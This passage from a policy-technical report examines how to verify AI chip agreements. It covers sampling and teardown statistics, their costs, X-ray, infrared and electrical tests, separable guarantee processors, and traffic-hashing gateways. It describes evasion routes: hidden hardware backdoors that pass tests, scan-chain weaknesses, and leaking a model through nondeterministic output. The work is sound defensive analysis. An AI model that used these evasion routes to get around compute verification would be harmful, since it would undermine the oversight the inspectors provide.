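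A second laboratory could examine the preserved layer or the sister chips. Accepting a finding only when two laboratories confirm it independently would make false alarms much rarer, but it would also miss more tampered chips. Two laboratories that each recognise 80% of tampered chips would both recognise only 64%. With 1,000 tampered chips on the register, the sample would have to grow from about 370 chips to about 470 to keep the detection probability at 95%. Two teams working from the same images would tend to make the same mistakes.

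If the dispute remains unresolved, the parties could use the rule for doubtful seals. They would treat the chip as neither clean nor a proven violation and draw more chips with the same history.

### After one confirmed tampered chip

One confirmed case in a sample of 298 says little about the extent of the tampering. On a register of 100,000 chips, it is consistent with anything from about nine tampered chips to about 1,900. The parties need more samples before they can tell an isolated case from a large operation, and the agreement should say in advance how they will get them:

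1. On the same day, the host switches off the other chips in the tampered chip's production batch and handling group. The inspector stops accepting their attestations.
2. Within a few days, the parties draw ten more chips at random from each group. If all ten from a group are clean, perfect teardowns would rule out tampering in more than about a quarter of it, with 95% confidence.
3. If they find a second tampered chip, its groups stay off, and the parties sample chips with a similar history at every site.
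4. If they find no more, the first chip still counts as a violation, but the remaining chips return to work. The next two rounds include extra chips from the same groups.
5. Penalties against a government wait until the evidence shows who could have made the alteration.

If the production batch has 500 chips and the handling group has 250, the host would lose the use of about 750 chips while the laboratory worked, less than 1% of its stock. An honest host could tolerate that for months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a harsher rule that could apply if tampering were found in several unrelated groups. If the treaty's technical body judges that verification can't give enough assurance about some hardware, the owner must power it off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off.

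The fifth step matters most when the chips are imported. If the alteration could have been made only in a factory, and the factory or vendor is in the inspector's country, the host may be the victim. The inspector's government could otherwise have a few altered chips shipped to its rival, wait for inspectors to find one in a random sample, and then demand a shutdown. To remove this incentive, the agreement could make the exporting country replace any chips the host must switch off because of factory tampering.

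## Cheaper tests and separable security parts as ways to destroy fewer chips

On a register of 100,000 chips, the parties need 298 perfect teardowns for a 95% chance of catching a host that has tampered with 1,000 chips, and 2,950 if it has tampered with only 100. The US list price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips is about $550,000, according to The Next Web (2026). Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April 2026 that these servers sold for about $1 million each in China, where a crackdown on smuggling had cut supply. If each server holds eight chips, as Nvidia's own DGX B300 does, one chip costs about $68,750 in the United States and $125,000 in China, including its share of the rest of the server.

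| | 298 chips | 2,950 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the American price | $20 million | $203 million |
| Chips at the Chinese price | $37 million | $369 million |
| Microscope time to scan one layer of each whole die | about 1,000 years | about 10,000 years |
| Microscope time to scan one layer of a 1 mm² security module on each | about 1.2 years | about 12 years |

There seems to be no published figure for how long it takes to tear down a modern AI chip. The microscope times assume an H100-sized die and the speed that Puschner and colleagues reached on a 28-nanometre chip in 2023. At that speed, scanning one layer of 298 whole dies within a year would take about 1,000 microscopes. Flashbots puts the price of a precise electron microscope in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the microscopes would cost at least ten times as much as the chips.

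### Who pays for the destroyed chips

A draw of 298 chips destroys 0.3% of the host's stock, and a draw of 2,950 destroys about 3%. Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that AI developers might accept security hardware that adds 1–2% to their costs in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demand it and 20% if leaders strongly support it. The 5% would allow one draw of 2,950 a year but not four.

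If the host bears the whole loss, the inspector has little reason to accept a smaller sample. If the inspector pays the price of a new chip for each used one destroyed, the host profits from every draw. Having the inspector pay the value of a used chip avoids both problems. When both sides have similar stocks, the payments roughly cancel out.

Compensating the host with money may not be enough if it can't legally buy replacements. The exporting country could license one new chip for each chip destroyed, but the host might then suspect that someone had altered the replacements on the way. The host could ask to pick them at random from the vendor's stock. Inside the host country, some companies would lose more in the draw than others, so the owners could pay into a common fund in proportion to the chips they have registered.

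### A cheap test first, then a few teardowns

Most chips in a random sample are sound, and destroying them is the main cost. The parties could instead give a larger random sample a quick test that leaves the chips working, then tear down the chips with odd results and a few picked at random from those that passed.

Suppose the host has tampered with 100 of its 100,000 chips and the parties test 10,000. The test flags half of the tampered chips in the sample and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. The formula for imperfect teardowns gives a probability of (1 − 0.5 × 0.1)^100, or about 0.6%, that all 100 escape detection, so the test catches at least one about 99.4% of the time.

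The parties would have to tear down about 105 flagged chips, about 100 of them sound, which would cost $7 million at the American price. Without the quick test, they would need 4,500 teardowns, costing $309 million, for a 99% chance of finding at least one bad chip. If they used the quick test but tore down only a random half of the flagged chips, the chance would still be about 92%.

More generally, about n/s quick tests can replace n random teardowns, where s is the quick test's sensitivity. If its false-alarm rate is f, inspectors tear down about f × n/s sound chips, so the quick test saves chips whenever f is smaller than s. In the example, it reduces the number of sound chips destroyed by a factor of about 50.

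Testing a chip costs less than destroying it, even if the chip can't be used during the test. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a B300 to a large cloud company at $2.26 an hour. If each of the 10,000 tests idled a whole eight-chip server for a day, the downtime would cost about $4.3 million.

All of this assumes that the test can detect the tampering. If it can't, it flags tampered chips no more often than sound ones, and tearing down the 100 or so flagged chips is no better than tearing down 100 at random. The chance of including a tampered chip is then below 10%. A host that knows how the test works will look for an alteration that passes it. The test rules out the easier alterations, but to keep a 95% chance of catching a host that can make one that passes, the parties would still need 2,950 random teardowns.

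Nuclear inspectors also combine quick and precise methods, as Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann describe, and the combination works better for them. In the earlier store of 12,000 items, a state that emptied items would have to empty 75. A quick instrument is enough to detect an emptied item, but inspectors must check 470 items with it. If the state instead took 2% per item, a quick instrument might miss the loss, but the state would have to take from 3,750 items. Precise measurements of eight random items would then have a 95% chance of including one of them.

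The less a state takes from each item, the more items it has to open, so the slow method needs only a small sample. This doesn't hold for chips, because making the tampering harder to see doesn't force the host to tamper with more of them. One cut wire that disables a signature check may be as useful to the host as a large added circuit.

### What X-rays, infrared light and electrical tests can show

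X-ray ptychography comes closest to replacing a teardown. Researchers shine a narrow X-ray beam through the chip and record the interference patterns behind it. A computer then reconstructs a three-dimensional image from those patterns. *Nothing can hide from ptychographic X ray laminography* (2022) describes images, published in 2017, of the copper wiring in an Intel Pentium processor. In 2024, a team from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute and the University of Southern California reached a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits*. That should be fine enough for current chips, since Flashbots notes that even in a "2-nanometre" process the metal lines are about 20 nanometres apart.

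The X-rays these methods need are hard to get. Dorschel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the methods still require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that can be as large as a building. Flashbots considers the methods too expensive to use widely. They could be used to recheck a few flagged chips before anyone destroys them, but not to screen 10,000. Ordinary industrial X-ray machines are much easier to obtain. They can't show transistors, but they may reveal an extra component or a second die in the package.

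Infrared imaging is cheaper. Short-wave infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so a camera behind the chip can show where the lowest metal layer has gaps. An examiner can tell which areas contain no transistors, but can't see individual transistors or the wiring above them. The method could reveal a large added circuit. For example, a backdoor that waits for one particular 64-bit number needs more than 100 logic gates, or over 400 transistors, which Flashbots thinks may be large enough to detect. An examiner would probably miss a swapped cell or a cut wire in the upper layers.

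The camera also needs a clear view of the back of the silicon, so examiners would have to remove the heat sink, and they couldn't use the method through a tamper-detecting mesh or epoxy. The parties to an agreement might therefore have to choose between a chip that is easy to inspect and one that is hard to open. Flashbots lists how well the method works on smaller chip features as an open research question.

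Electrical tests are the most practical in 2026, because factories already test every chip. Examiners can feed a chip many inputs and check the outputs, or measure its power use for signs that it leaks secrets. These tests may find a backdoor that is always active. Trial and error is very unlikely to find one that activates only on a specific 64-bit number, because trying every number at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Some chips also have scan chains, circuits that let a tester set and read the chip's internal state directly. Flashbots warns that a backdoor may be able to evade scan chains, and that the chains give an attacker another way to extract secrets.

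Electrical tests can detect some changes that a microscope misses. For example, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor that gives every program the highest privileges, so a test program that tried a forbidden operation should expose it. They didn't try such tests, though, and they expect well-designed backdoors to be hard to detect this way.

Flashbots also suggests a test that could run continuously on every chip. A public source of randomness issues frequent challenges, and each chip must sign them within a set period. An attacker who needs several hours with a chip to extract its key would miss some of them. The test would not detect an attacker who already had the key, and ordinary failures would also cause missed challenges. The parties could respond to a missed challenge by adding the chip to the group for closer testing.

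The 50% sensitivity in the example is assumed, because none of these sources measures how often a quick test detects tampering in AI chips. The parties would have to measure it by trying the test on chips with planted alterations, as they would for teardowns.

### Destroying the security processor and keeping the accelerator

Moving the security functions out of AI chips could also reduce the number of chips that inspectors destroy. Baker and colleagues point out that when one chip both runs and verifies AI work, improving its security may require delaying or changing the whole product, which goes against the maker's commercial interests. They suggest specialised hardware for verification. If that hardware is a separate part, inspectors can destroy it and leave the AI chip in service.

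The flexHEG security processor, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor, is such a part. They propose to publish its design and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. If the security parts added 5% to the price of a B300, destroying 2,950 sets would cost about $10 million instead of $203 million. Imaging a small die also takes far less microscope time. Since the processor can be slower than the accelerator, a factory could make it with an older process, whose larger features are easier to image. But Flashbots notes that larger features also make a chip easier for an attacker to probe or alter.

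Petrie and Aarne describe several replaceable forms, including a plug-in card, the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, and a removable server-management module. Such parts could reach data centres sooner than a new accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work to displace older accelerators in frontier AI development.

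MacArthur and colleagues argued similarly for small modules in nuclear inspection. They described a neutron detector built from six separate slabs, so that an inspector could take away one slab instead of the whole detector. Small modules are cheaper to duplicate, and their complexity matters less because the inspector can examine them for as long as necessary in its own laboratory.

A separate guarantee processor would also let the parties draw a sample before installation, as in the Los Alamos method. For 1,000 accelerators, the manufacturer could deliver 1,100 processors. The parties would tear down 100 chosen at random and install the rest. At later inspections, they would remove a few installed processors at random, replace them from a jointly sealed stock and return the accelerators to service.

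This works only if technicians can remove the processor without ruining the accelerator. Some flexHEG enclosures would permanently disable the accelerator if anyone opened them, so each sample would destroy both parts. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that only shows evidence of tampering is enough for verification, and the parties could open and reseal one together. But they warn that an attacker may find it easier to disconnect an add-on part from the accelerator. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes spreading many security blocks through the accelerator. This makes the blocks harder to disable, but inspectors can't examine them without destroying the whole chip.

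A sound guarantee processor also doesn't prove that the accelerator beside it is sound. If the processor reads the accelerator's memory or operation counts, altered circuits in the accelerator could supply false data. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", which places the processor on the only path for data into and out of the accelerator. The processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box. It could also repeat a small part of the accelerator's calculations to check the results.

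Even an interlock would fail if someone had added a hidden radio link to the accelerator. An interlock that is a network card also monitors only the traffic that enters or leaves the server. Chips inside a server exchange data over faster direct links, and Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 chips this way. A forbidden run of 10^23 operations needs only about 33 H100s for 90 days, so it could fit inside one such system, and the card would carry only the training data in and the finished model out. The inspector would therefore still have to tear down some accelerators, although a small sample would be enough to find a factory change that affected thousands.

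### Verifying the traffic instead of the chips

Cankaya and colleagues would not use jointly trusted processors, citing Ilhan and colleagues' doubts about verifying how a chip was manufactured. Their 2026 design records everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

A gateway sits on every cable to the outside world. It overwrites the parts of each message header where the host could hide information, using random numbers both sides generate by commit-and-reveal. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, so the host can't signal through their timing. A processor that the inspector trusts then hashes the contents and sends the inspector only the hashes. The host checks the line to the inspector through an optical splitter, a passive part that copies the light without processing it. Each side can therefore check the other's equipment without trusting it.

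The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the host must send the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation. If the host has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 of these challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The statistics are the same as for sampling chips, but the challenges don't destroy any chips.

The design works only if physical monitoring ensures that no data can leave by another route and the host stores all the recorded traffic for as long as the inspector may ask for it. The gateway is meant to stop the host from secretly getting the results of a forbidden computation out, but it doesn't prevent the computation itself.

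The host could still hide information in the text that its AI models produce, because repeated runs of a model don't always give identical output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the models' output exactly repeatable would reduce the leak. Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only in a software simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. They cite existing equipment that does similar filtering at full speed.

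If the gateway worked, altered chips would be less useful to the host, because falsifying a chip's logs wouldn't get the results out of the building. The inspector would then worry more about hidden transmitters on chips and circuit boards. Transmitters are much larger than altered transistors, so an ordinary X-ray machine might find them without a teardown.
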